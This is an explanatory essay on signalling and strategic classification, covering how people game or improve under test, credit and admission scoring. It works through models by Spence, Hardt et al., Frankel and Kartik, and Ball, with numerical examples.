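# Gaming or Improvement: Signalling and Strategic Classification When Responses to Evaluation Have Value

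## What is the difference between gaming an evaluation and improving under it?

Universities, employers, banks and search engines score people and organisations on what they can observe, and those being scored respond. Economists have studied these responses since the 1970s as signalling, and computer scientists have studied them more recently as strategic classification. Researchers in both fields ask how useful a score is once people know how it works, and whether an evaluator should want people to respond at all.

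When a student prepares for a university's admission test, the university is the *evaluator*, which scores applicants by some rule and acts on the result. The student is the *agent*, who can respond to that rule. The test score is a *feature*, something about the student that the university can observe. The student's *quality* is how well they will do on the course, which the university cares about but cannot observe directly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that such an assessment can both pick out the strongest applicants and give all applicants a reason to get stronger.

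Suppose a test has a question on right-angled triangles. A student who learns Pythagoras' theorem scores higher because they know more geometry, which is *improvement*. The student could instead *game* the test by memorising 3-4-5 and the few other whole-number triples that examiners like to use, which raises the score without improving the student's geometry. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) cites this trick from a preparation book for the Massachusetts state tests.

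Another kind of response, the *informative response*, leaves quality unchanged but helps the evaluator see it. A geometry student who has never used a multiple-choice answer sheet may get a score that understates what she knows. An afternoon with a practice paper can correct this without teaching her any more geometry. Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard who is otherwise critical of coaching, accepts that it may be desirable when an unusual format would lower scores.

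Whether a response raises quality is a separate question from whether it informs the evaluator. Suppose three applicants, Ada, Ben and Cara, have qualities of 50, 60 and 70. Each applicant's score is their quality plus luck on the day, which adds 2 points for Ada, adds 6 for Ben and takes away 7 for Cara. The university has one place and gives it to the top scorer.

| | Ada | Ben | Cara | Who gets the place |
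|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 50 | 60 | 70 | |
| Score with no preparation | 52 | 66 | 63 | Ben |
| Score if each learns 10 points' worth of material | 62 | 76 | 73 | Ben |
| Score if each learns 10 points' worth of tricks | 62 | 76 | 73 | Ben |
| Score if only Ada learns tricks, worth 20 points | 72 | 66 | 63 | Ada |

When all three applicants learn the same amount of material, they become better students, but the university makes the same mistake in ranking them that it would have made anyway. When they all learn the same amount of tricks instead, their scores are identical to those after real learning, so the university cannot tell from the scores which happened, but its ranking is no less accurate. The ranking becomes less accurate when only one applicant learns the tricks.

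### Spence's model of schooling

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes the opposite case, in which schooling reveals workers' productivity without raising it. Low-productivity workers produce 1 and high-productivity workers produce 2. Before hiring, an employer can see how much schooling each applicant has but not which group they belong to. An amount *y* of schooling costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker only *y*/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

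Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units of schooling produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays accordingly. Applicants then have no reason to choose any amount of schooling other than zero or exactly *y*\*. Low-productivity workers stay out of school if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. High-productivity workers go if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, for example, a worker who skips school nets 1, while one who goes nets 0.5 if low-productivity and 1.25 if high-productivity. The workers the employer hires then produce what it expected, which confirms its belief.

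All of this depends on an extra unit of schooling costing the more productive worker less, which economists call the *single-crossing condition*. If we draw curves through the combinations of schooling and wage that each type of worker finds equally good, a curve for one type crosses a curve for another only once. To see why the condition permits full separation, suppose a unit of schooling costs the low type *a* and the high type *b*, and the wage gap between them is 1. The entry requirement must be above 1/*a* to keep the low type out and below 1/*b* to be worthwhile for the high type. Such a requirement exists only if *b* is smaller than *a*. The same reasoning applies with many types: each takes just enough schooling to deter the type below from copying it, and finds the extra schooling worthwhile because it costs it less.

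If schooling costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence showed that employers might go on requiring schooling anyway, even though it neither raises productivity nor reveals it. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, *y* units of schooling cost both groups *y*, and the employer pays the average product of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units and 1 to anyone with less. Everyone gets 0.4 units, because that leaves them with 1.1 after the cost of schooling instead of 1 without it, and the employer never sees any evidence that would change its mind.

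Informative responses can also leave the people being evaluated worse off. In the separating case with *y*\* at 1.5 and equal groups, both groups would be better off if the employer ignored schooling and paid everyone 1.5. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 would sort workers no better and would leave the able ones worse off. Spence grants that matching people to the right jobs may have value not counted here.

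Even when schooling teaches something, it does not always provide information about the student. Spence observes that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it, and it may stop working as a signal.

Where single crossing holds, gaming does little harm to the accuracy of an evaluation. Frankel and Kartik (2021) note in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that under the standard form of the condition, the evaluator can match each agent's treatment perfectly to that agent's type, however much the agents manipulate. Manipulation destroys information only when something breaks the link between higher quality and easier signalling. Agents may differ, for example, in *gaming ability*, meaning how strongly each one responds to a given incentive.

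### Strategic classification and fixed labels

Computer scientists came to the problem from machine learning, where a classifier trained on past applicants is supposed to work on future ones. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home. If a school used this in admissions, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

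The model is a game with two moves. First, the evaluator publishes a rule *f*, which assigns every possible set of features either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then an agent with features *x* changes them to *x*′, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), to maximize *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected agent changes its features only if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The evaluator wants *f*(*x*′) to match the agent's true label, which is quality in yes-or-no form. In this game the true label depends on the original *x*, and nothing the agent does can change it.

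Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books do well and others do not, and that each extra book costs 0.04. If the school sets its bar at 100 books, every family with 51 to 99 will buy enough to reach it. If it sets the bar at 149, a family with 100 books needs 49 more, at a cost of 1.96, and buys them. A family with 99 needs 50 more, at a cost of 2, and does not buy them. The school now classifies everyone correctly, but families with 100 to 148 books have to buy some they will not read. Their purchases are an informative but rather wasteful response. The scheme works for a reason close to Spence's, which is that the bar is cheaper to reach for the families the school wants.

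Hardt and colleagues showed how to learn a nearly optimal rule of this sort from labelled examples when costs are *separable*, meaning roughly that the cost of a move is a number for the destination minus a number for the starting point. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were fairly inaccurate. Spam suits the model well because rewording a message to get past a filter doesn't change whether its sender is a spammer.

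A student who takes a course is a different matter. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, list what fixed labels rule out: coursework that makes an applicant readier for university, training that makes a worker more productive, financial discipline that makes a borrower likelier to repay. The difference comes down to one symbol in the definition of a mistake. Write *y*(*x*) for the true label of someone with features *x*:

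- with fixed labels, the error is the probability that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*);
- with labels that can change, it is the probability that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*′).

Suppose an applicant is not ready for university in September, studies all year, and meets the admission standard in June. If labels are fixed, the applicant still counts as unqualified, so admitting them is an error that the best rule is designed to avoid. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly complain that earlier work tends to treat all strategic effort as undesirable. A rule that no one could influence would end gaming, but it would also remove the test's incentive to study.

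Letting labels change is also risky. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the statistical relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people move, so that anyone who acquires the features of a successful applicant acquires the same chance of success. That is plausible for coursework but absurd for the attic full of books, and they defend the assumption only where features are skills or substantive credentials "rather than mere signals". The right version of the error for a given feature depends on whether changing the feature changes the outcome, which is a causal question, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

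### Commitment and the fixed-point rule

The evaluator in Hardt and colleagues' game has the power of *commitment*, which means it can publish a rule and keep to it even when another rule would fit the resulting data better.

Many evaluators instead keep updating their rule, as Frankel and Kartik describe. Suppose a university studies students who had no reason to prepare for its test, and finds that each extra point on the test goes with one extra point of quality. It bases its admission rule on that estimate. Applicants then start preparing for the test, and the estimate no longer holds. The university collects new data and changes the weight it gives to scores, applicants adjust again, and the cycle repeats, perhaps until the weight stops changing. A *fixed-point rule* is one at which this process can stop, because the rule already makes the best use of the data that agents produce in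 response to it.

In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the rule's *sensitivity*, which is how much the decision changes when the feature rises by one unit, is 1 at the start and 0.7 at the fixed point. If the university sets 0.7 and re-estimates on the data that follow, it gets 0.7 again. A university that can commit to a rule might instead choose 0.6 to give applicants less reason to manipulate, and keep it even though the new data would justify about 0.75.

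Spence's employer is also at a fixed point, because its beliefs about schooling produce the evidence that confirms them. Competition tends to push evaluators toward a fixed point. According to Frankel and Kartik, a college that gave SAT scores less weight than its own data warranted would put itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Committing to a lower weight is therefore more realistic for a dominant search engine or a government agency than for one college among hundreds.

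### Koretz's seven kinds of test preparation

The usual reference for this problem is Goodhart's law, named after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Frankel and Kartik give its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who work with school tests knew about the problem long before anyone modelled it. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, warned that rewarding high scores would make the behaviour on the test the real goal of teaching, and that scores would then correlate less well with what they stood for.

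Neither warning distinguishes learning from tricks. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) does, by sorting test preparation according to whether the gains it produces are meaningful or inflated. It lists seven kinds. The agents are teachers, the feature is their students' scores, and quality is what the students know of the whole subject. Most of the examples below come from GBH's *Why the Atlanta Testing Scandal Matters* (2014), an article about school employees whom prosecutors accused of falsifying test results.

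1. Working more effectively: finding better ways to teach.
2. Teaching more: spending more time on it overall.
3. Working harder: setting more homework, or harder assignments.
4. Reallocation: shifting time towards the subjects and types of question on the test.
5. Alignment: matching the curriculum more closely to the material on the test.
6. Coaching: drilling students on old test papers.
7. Cheating: altering the answer sheets.

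Advocates of high-stakes tests hope for better teaching, more teaching and harder work, all of which are improvement. Cheating and most coaching are gaming. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists "directing effort" among the intended effects of such tests, and coaching, reallocation and cheating among the unintended ones. The same pressure on teachers can produce all of these effects.

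Reallocation and alignment are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. If a teacher drops statistics to make time for algebra because the test is mostly algebra, the students do learn more algebra. No single answer on the test is misleading, but the total overstates how much mathematics they know. Whether quality went up depends on how much the evaluator cares about statistics. According to GBH's article, teaching to a test can be a very good thing if the test captures everything important. Koretz disagreed in Education Week (2008), arguing that even a test that is right on target will yield inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that matters. He added that some of the most serious inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, under a testing programme built around the state's own standards. Koretz's argument is stronger, because a test of ordinary length can only sample a subject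 and will nearly always omit something important.

The harm from inflation also depends on how even it is across teachers. Koretz notes that if every teacher's scores were inflated to the same degree, their rankings would stay the same, as they did for Ada, Ben and Cara when all three learned the same tricks. But Koretz and colleagues found that inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of students and schools.

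## How does manipulation make a score less informative?

Scores mislead most when some people inflate them more than others, and *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how this happens. Each agent in the model has two traits. One is the *natural action*, which is what the agent would do if nothing depended on it, such as the score a student would get on a test no university would see. The other is gaming ability, which may be higher because a student has a good tutor or badly wants the place. The university wants to know the natural action but sees only a score that depends on both traits.

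Suppose Dina would naturally score 60 and Evan 68. A full unit of incentive adds 20 points to Dina's score and 4 to Evan's, and half a unit adds half as much. With no incentive, Evan is 8 points ahead. With half a unit, both score 70 and the university cannot tell them apart. With a full unit, Dina leads 80 to 72.

This can happen because Spence's single-crossing condition, under which the next point always costs the better candidate less, fails here. If inflating a score by *d* points costs *d*²/(2γ), where γ is gaming ability, the next point costs roughly *d*/γ. At a score of 69, the next point costs Evan less than Dina (1/4 against 9/20), but at 80 it costs Evan three times as much (12/4 against 20/20). Once an evaluator rewards high scores, people with high natural actions end up at the same scores as people who are merely good at raising them.

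Frankel and Kartik's main result is that as incentives grow, either because more is at stake or because the action is easier to manipulate, the action becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Suppose that the two traits have the same variance across students and are uncorrelated, and that a score is the natural action plus *t* times gaming ability, where *t* rises with incentives. The natural action then accounts for 1/(1 + *t*²) of the variance in scores, and gaming ability for the rest. The natural action's share is 100 per cent when *t* is 0, 50 per cent when *t* is 1 and 20 per cent when *t* is 2.

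A sensible evaluator responds to manipulation by relying less on the score, which weakens the incentive to inflate it. But Frankel and Kartik show, under fairly general assumptions, that higher stakes leave the evaluator knowing less about the natural action even after this adjustment.

Manipulation makes it risky to share data with more users. Suppose only banks see people's credit scores, and then landlords start checking them too. The landlords learn something new. But a good score is now worth more, so people put more work into raising theirs, and the banks can learn less about their borrowers than before. Frankel and Kartik present this as a new kind of externality, in which additional observers of an action leave existing observers less informed.

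### Supervisors, managers and donors

The basic idea is older. In Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), a supervisor reports on a worker's performance, and the firm does not know how much the supervisor likes the worker. The firm fines the supervisor for reports that stray from its own information. The supervisor's best choice is to shade the report by

bias = liking × weight of the report in the worker's pay ÷ size of the fine.

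The more a worker's pay depends on the report, the less accurate the report is. Prendergast and Topel cite 1987 work by Bjerke and colleagues, who found that Navy supervisors thought about what a high or low rating would lead to and distorted their ratings accordingly.

The firm in this model also uses the reports to decide which job suits each worker, so a biased report harms both pay decisions and job assignments. Where favouritism is harmful on balance, Prendergast and Topel conclude that firms should give appraisals less weight in pay than their accuracy seems to justify, and give more to things a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority. If workers do not mind risk, the firm should ignore the appraisal in setting pay and use it only to assign jobs. However, supervisors enjoy the power to favour workers, and a firm that can charge them properly for it may want more favouritism.

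In 2000 Fischer and Verrecchia applied similar reasoning to company accounts. Nguyen's lecture slides on their model, *Reporting Bias* (2015), explain that investors cannot fully correct for bias in an earnings report because they do not know exactly what the manager stands to gain from it. Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model is about good deeds, which may come from generosity or from a wish to look generous. Frankel and Kartik took the linear equations of their model from these two papers.

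### How much weight should the evaluator give the score?

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik work out what an evaluator should do about all this. The evaluator sees an agent's action *x* and makes a decision *Y*, such as the size of a scholarship, using the linear rule

*Y* = β*x* + β₀.

Here β is the rule's sensitivity, or the weight it gives to the score, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average decision. Agents want *Y* to be high. An agent with natural action η and gaming ability γ gets a payoff of

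*Y* − (*x* − η)²/(2*m*γ),

where *m* measures how easy the action is for everyone to manipulate. Raising *x* by one unit brings the agent β, and the cost of the last unit is (*x* − η)/(*m*γ). The agent stops where these are equal, which gives

*x* = η + *m*β*γ*.

An agent's inflation is thus the product of the action's manipulability (*m*), the weight the evaluator gives the action, and the agent's gaming ability. The bias in Prendergast and Topel's model has the same form, except that the supervisor's liking for the worker replaces gaming ability, and a bigger fine reduces the bias as a smaller *m* reduces inflation.

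The evaluator wants *Y* to be as close as possible to η, so its loss is the average of (*Y* − η)². This is the sum of two parts. The *information loss* is the average squared error of the best linear estimate of η from the observed *x*. The *misallocation loss* is the average squared difference between that estimate and the *Y* the evaluator chooses. An evaluator that took agents' behaviour as given would set the misallocation loss to zero. But β also affects the information loss, because it changes how much agents game.

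Take the simplest case, in which *m* is 1, natural actions and gaming ability both have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Scores then have a variance of 1 + β². If the evaluator gathers data and fits a line to predict η from *x*, the slope of that line, called the *regression coefficient*, is 1/(1 + β²). The decision misses η by β²γ − (1 − β)η plus a constant, and the best choice of β₀ removes the average error. That leaves a total loss of

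(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to real differences between agents. The second is the cost of rewarding differences in gaming. Four rules are worth comparing:

| Rule | Weight on the score (β) | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment optimum | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
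| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive: assume nobody games | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the constant rule, nobody has a reason to game, so scores reveal natural actions perfectly, but the evaluator doesn't use them. The naive rule uses the slope of 1 that the evaluator found in data from before anyone had a reason to game. Even with the best intercept, it does exactly as badly as ignoring the score. A naive evaluator would also miss the rise in the average score, and so would do even worse unless average gaming ability were zero.

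At the fixed point, the weight equals the slope it produces, so β = 1/(1 + β²), which means β³ + β = 1 and β is 0.682. An evaluator that starts from the naive rule and keeps refitting its line will move through weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, converging to 0.682. Refitting does not always converge. If *m* is 10 instead of 1, the fixed point is 0.2, but an evaluator that jumps to its latest estimate each time ends up alternating between weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. When the evaluator relies on the score, everyone games it, so the evaluator lowers the weight to almost nothing, and then everyone stops gaming. The evaluator would have to adjust the weight gradually to reach the fixed point.

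The same equations show how much the evaluator's loss grows as the stakes rise. For any *m*, the fixed point solves *m*²β³ + β = 1, and the loss there is 1 − β. Doubling *m* from 1 to 2 lowers the weight from 0.682 to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.318 to 0.5. If landlords' interest in credit scores doubled the value of a good one, a bank that could previously account for 68 per cent of the variation in creditworthiness could now account for only half.

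### Why the best rule is flatter than the fixed point

The total loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives 2β³ + β = 1 and a weight of 0.590. This is lower than the fixed point, and Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight is lower in general for this model. They call lowering the weight in this way *flattening* the rule.

If an evaluator at the fixed point lowers its weight by 0.01, people game less and the information loss falls by about 0.0064. The misallocation loss rises by only about 0.0004, because it starts at its minimum of zero, where the curve is flat. Lowering the weight by 0.02 instead roughly doubles the reduction in information loss, to 0.0128, but roughly quadruples the added misallocation loss, to about 0.0015. Economists call this a first-order gain at a second-order cost. The evaluator should keep lowering the weight until the next small step would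 add as much misallocation loss as it removes in information loss, which happens at a weight of 0.590.

An evaluator that follows this advice gives scores less weight than its own data would support. A weight of 0.590 reduces gaming, which makes scores more informative and raises the regression coefficient to about 0.74. If the evaluator then raised the weight to that level, gaming would increase again.

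In this case, the best weight reduces the loss by only about 9 per cent relative to the fixed point. Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from taking account of gaming at all. As gaming gets easier, both weights fall towards zero, but when natural actions and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least about 0.79 times the fixed-point weight.

### Competing evaluators

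With the same numbers, competition pushes evaluators back to the fixed point. Suppose a hundred colleges all give test scores a weight of 0.590. Applicants decide how much to prepare based on colleges in general, so one college's rule has almost no effect on the scores it receives. The regression coefficient in that college's data is 0.74. If it raises its own weight to 0.74, its loss falls from 0.289 to 0.258, because it makes full use of scores that the other colleges' lower weights have kept fairly informative.

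The other colleges have the same reason to raise their weights. As they do so, applicants prepare more and the coefficient falls. The process can stop only at a weight of 0.682, where no college can do better by changing only its own weight. Every college then has a loss of 0.318, which is higher than if they had all kept their weights at 0.590.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that in a competitive market, a government might impose the flatter rule, or colluding evaluators might aim for it. They also suggest that admissions may be less accurate the more competitive the college sector is. They don't prove this, since their model has a single evaluator, but the argument is strong if no college is big enough to influence how students prepare.

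### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In the main model, the score loses information only because people differ in gaming ability, γ. If γ were the same for everyone, the evaluator could subtract the inflation. Flattening can still help in that case if scores have a ceiling. Frankel and Kartik give an example with two possible actions, which we can think of as having a certificate or not. Suppose that 60 per cent of applicants are qualified and all of these have the certificate, while the rest can get it by cheating at a cost of 0.4. The evaluator wants its decision to be close to 1 for qualified applicants and to 0 for the others.

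A naive evaluator gives 1 to applicants with the certificate and 0 to those without, so everyone gets one, and the average squared error is 0.4. At the fixed point, the evaluator knows that everyone has a certificate and gives each holder 0.6. Applicants still gain by getting one, so everyone does, and the error is 0.24. An evaluator that can commit to its scores in advance can promise 0.76 to holders and 0.36 to everyone else. Unqualified applicants don't gain by cheating when the gap is only 0.4, so the error falls to about 0.09. The certificate now shows the evaluator who is qualified, but the scheme works only because the evaluator keeps its promise not to act fully on that knowledge.

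The effect of manipulation also depends on the correlation between natural action and gaming ability. It may be positive for students, since money helps with both schooling and test preparation. It could easily be negative for online sellers, if those who buy fake reviews also sell lower-quality products. The worst sellers then inflate their ratings the most, which narrows the spread of ratings. A one-point gap in ratings can then represent more than one point of quality, so the best weight on the rating can be above 1.

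A negative correlation can also produce several fixed points. With a correlation of −0.99, variances of 1 and an *m* of 0.24, there are three, at weights of about 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8. An evaluator that keeps refitting its rule could get stuck at a bad one. The optimal weight is about 1.5, and Frankel and Kartik prove that it is always below every positive fixed point.

Under these conditions, commitment can bring a far larger gain than the 9 per cent in the uncorrelated case. When the correlation is extremely close to −1 and *m* is just above 0.25, a weight of 2 gives ratings about half the spread of true quality. Doubling the ratings restores the full spread, so nearly every decision is right. The only fixed point is a weight of around 4. At that weight, bad sellers inflate their ratings so much that they look the same as good ones, and the evaluator does about as badly as it would with no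 data. This is an extreme case, chosen to show what is possible.

Frankel and Kartik also treat effort as pure gaming, and their evaluator cares only about accuracy. In the uncorrelated case with *m* at 1, moving from the fixed point to the optimum cuts each agent's gaming costs by a quarter. An evaluator that cares about those costs, such as a government deciding who is eligible for a benefit, has reason to flatten its rule further. The advice to flatten can reverse if the evaluator values effort or gaming ability for its own sake.

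The last major restriction is to linear rules. Frankel and Kartik accept that nonlinear rules would typically do better, but defend linear ones as simple and easy to commit to. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) constructs a nonlinear fixed point that can beat the best linear rule when gaming ability varies enough. It requires the evaluator to punish anyone whose score is not exactly one of two set values, and Ball does not think it realistic. Ball also proves that when agents differ in gaming ability in the way the model assumes, no equilibrium without commitment, linear or nonlinear, gives the evaluator as much information as seeing agents' traits directly would.

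### Scores that combine several features

Most scores combine several features, some easier to manipulate than others. Ball's main example is the FICO credit score, which had about 90 per cent of the American market when he wrote. Its inputs include the length of a borrower's credit history and the utilisation rate, which is the share of available credit in use. People can lower their utilisation rate by spreading the same spending over more cards, which does not make them less likely to default. A long credit history is harder to fake.

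In Ball's model, each agent has a natural level and a gaming ability for each feature. As in the model with one score, an agent inflates a feature by the feature's weight in the decision times the agent's ability to game it. The loss of information depends less on how easy a feature is to game than on how much agents differ in their ability to game it.

Ball compares three arrangements, which differ in how much commitment they involve:

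- *Signalling*: the lender sees every feature and makes the best use of them, as at a fixed point.
- *Scoring*: an intermediary such as FICO commits to a set of weights, and the lender sees only the total.
- *Screening*: the lender itself commits to a rule, as in Frankel and Kartik's optimum.

An intermediary has less freedom than a lender that can commit in advance. If FICO shrank all its weights, lenders would notice that small differences in scores now meant large differences in risk, and would scale the scores back up. The intermediary therefore has to choose a score that lenders have no reason to adjust. With a single feature, it cannot improve the score, because lenders can work out the feature from any linear score. With two or more, it can put less weight on a feature that some people game more than others, and compensate by putting more weight on another.

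In Ball's running example there are two features, and before any gaming they are equally accurate guides to quality. Call them credit history and utilisation, with utilisation measured so that a higher number is better. Suppose that gaming ability is twice as spread out for utilisation as for history. Solving Ball's equations gives these weights and losses, where a loss of 1 would mean learning nothing:

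| Arrangement | Weight on history | Weight on utilisation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: assume nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Signalling | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Scoring | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Screening | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A lender who could see the components of the score would want to change the weights to 0.335 for history and 0.289 for utilisation, because the score overweights history and underweights utilisation. The lender may know this, but it sees only the total and cannot tell whether a particular borrower's score comes from a long history or a low utilisation rate. Hiding the components solves part of the lender's commitment problem by removing the temptation to reweight them.

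In this example, allowing for gaming reduces the loss by about 0.018, and moving from signalling to scoring reduces it by less than 0.001 more. Ball shows that scoring is strictly better than signalling for almost all parameter values, but the gain can be this small, and a lender might reasonably care more about measuring another feature.

The theory also implies that, at least when the natural errors in different features are unrelated, an intermediary's score should put less weight on some features than a lender would choose after seeing the data. These include features for which gaming ability varies a lot and, more surprisingly, features that would be very accurate if nobody gamed them. Most of the noise in such an accurate feature comes from gaming, and a lower weight reduces it, whereas most of the noise in a crude feature would be there anyway. The accurate feature should still get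 more weight than an otherwise identical crude one, but by a smaller margin than the lender would choose.

As the table shows, a lender with full commitment would put less weight on both features than the intermediary does. Borrowers would then spend less on gaming on average, although those who are especially good at gaming might prefer the intermediary's score, because decisions vary more under it. Ball leaves open whether competing intermediaries could keep any of the gains from scoring. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues estimated a screening model similar to Ball's, and their rule outperformed one trained without regard to manipulation.

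## When does an evaluator gain by encouraging manipulation?

Flattening a rule helps an evaluator that cares only about natural actions. But a university might also want students who are good at preparing for tests, since they may prepare well for its own exams. A firm might want the extra work that people do to impress it. Agents respond to a given rule in the same way whatever the evaluator wants, but an evaluator that values the response may do better by encouraging it.

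### When gaming ability is worth knowing

Frankel and Kartik give the example of a firm deciding which employees to give its most important tasks. The firm looks at each employee's output on an earlier project, which depends on talent and on how much each unit of the employee's effort adds. In the model, the second trait is gaming ability, and it may well also matter for the next task.

They therefore change the evaluator's target from η, the natural action, to

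(1 − κ)η + κγ,

where κ is the weight on gaming ability γ, between 0 and 1. Extra effort is then an informative response, because it changes neither trait but makes gaming ability show up in the score.

Agents still choose *x* = η + *m*βγ, so the decision is βη + *m*β²γ plus a constant. If both traits have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the evaluator's loss is

(β − (1 − κ))² + (*m*β² − κ)².

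The first term is the cost of giving natural actions the wrong weight, and the second is the cost of giving gaming ability the wrong weight. The evaluator has only β with which to get both right. It can do so perfectly if β = 1 − κ and *m*β² = κ, which requires *m*(1 − κ)² = κ. The solution between 0 and 1 is

κ̄ = 1 − (√(1 + 4*m*) − 1)/(2*m*).

Frankel and Kartik prove, for uncorrelated traits, that the evaluator should flatten the fixed-point rule if κ is below κ̄ and steepen it if κ is above κ̄. When *m* is 1, the threshold is 0.382:

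| Weight on gaming ability (κ) | Fixed-point β | Best β | Loss at fixed point | Loss at best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.590 | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.603 | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.473 | 0.670 | 0.407 | 0.344 |

Suppose a university values both traits equally, so κ is 0.5. At the fixed point, scores contain only 0.59 units of gaming ability for each unit of natural action, and the university would like this ratio to be one. A slightly steeper rule makes applicants prepare more, which brings the ratio closer to one. As with flattening, the gain in information is first-order and the loss from misallocation is second-order.

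The university should not raise the weight all the way to 1. Scores would then equal η + γ, which is exactly twice the target, so they would reveal the target perfectly. But the university would be reacting to scores twice as strongly as it should, and its loss would be 0.5, the same as if it ignored them.

A steeper rule requires commitment, just as a flatter one does. If the university set the weight at 0.630, refitting the rule to its data would give only about 0.583, and continued refitting would return the weight to 0.590.

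The threshold κ̄ rises with *m*, because scores that are easier to manipulate already reflect more gaming ability. It reaches 0.5 when *m* is 2. An evaluator with a κ of 0.45 should therefore steepen its rule if *m* is 1 and flatten it if *m* is 2. The variances of the two traits do not affect the threshold, because when κ equals κ̄ every agent gets exactly the right decision, however much agents differ. This holds even if the traits are correlated. Frankel and Kartik use the assumption that they are uncorrelated to show which way the evaluator should move when κ is above or below κ̄.

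### When the response itself is worth having

Frankel and Kartik also consider an evaluator that wants higher actions for their own sake. The firm's trial project may be real work that it can sell. A school may want its students to study, even if it does not care about test scores as such. The effort has already been made when the evaluator decides, so the best use of the data is the same as before and the fixed points do not move. But an evaluator that can commit to a rule will put more weight on the score to get more effort. Frankel and Kartik note that this could reverse the advice to flatten, but they do not work out when.

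The following extension of their model, which is not in their paper, gives an answer for the simplest case. Let *m* be 1, let both traits have a variance of 1 and no correlation, and let the evaluator care only about natural actions when it makes decisions. Now suppose each unit of *x* is also worth *v* to the evaluator, in the same units as its loss. Raising β by one unit raises the average action by the average gaming ability, *g*. The evaluator therefore minimises

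(1 − β)² + β⁴ − *vg*β,

and the best weight solves 4β³ + 2β = 2 + *vg*.

The best weight is 0.590 when *vg* is 0, as before, and 0.636 when *vg* is 0.3, which is still below the fixed point of 0.682. It passes the fixed point once *vg* exceeds about 0.635, and reaches 0.728 when *vg* is 1. When *vg* is 4, the best weight is 1, the same as under the naive rule.

Incentives produce more work when average gaming ability is high, but they also produce more noise when that ability varies widely. An evaluator therefore has most reason to encourage effort when everyone responds strongly and to about the same degree.

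Raising the weight from 0.590 to 0.728 increases the cost of each agent's effort by about half. If *g* is 2, an evaluator that ignores those costs should steepen the fixed-point rule once a unit of action is worth more than about 0.32, while one that counts them in full should do so only if a unit is worth more than 1.

If effort also raises quality, a good decision has to account for the improvement. Suppose that half of every point a student gains by preparing is real learning and the other half is tricks, and that the university wants to match its decision to what the student knows after preparing. The fixed-point weight is now 0.804, and the most accurate weight is 0.775. A university that cares only about accuracy should therefore still flatten its rule a little, because the tricks add noise. It has reason to steepen the rule only if it also values the learning. If it values each point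 of real learning at *v*, the best weight is above the fixed point when *vg* exceeds about 0.3. If all the gains were real, a weight of 1 would be perfectly accurate and there would be nothing to trade off.

### Schooling that teaches as well as signals

In Spence's basic model, schooling has no effect on productivity. The main alternative is the human capital model, in which schooling is an investment that makes people more productive. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the two models lead to very different conclusions about the best size and form of educational institutions. Schooling can both signal ability and raise productivity, and how much signalling wastes depends heavily on the mix.

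Suppose that *y* units of schooling cost a low-productivity worker *y*²/2 and a high-productivity worker *y*²/4. Without schooling, they produce 1 and 2 respectively. Each unit of schooling adds the same amount to either worker's output, and employers pay workers what they expect them to produce. The table shows the least schooling for high-productivity workers that separates the two groups and is at least as much as they would choose for the learning alone.

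| Output added per unit | Low group's schooling | High group's schooling if employers could see productivity | High group's schooling when it is a signal | Waste per high-productivity worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

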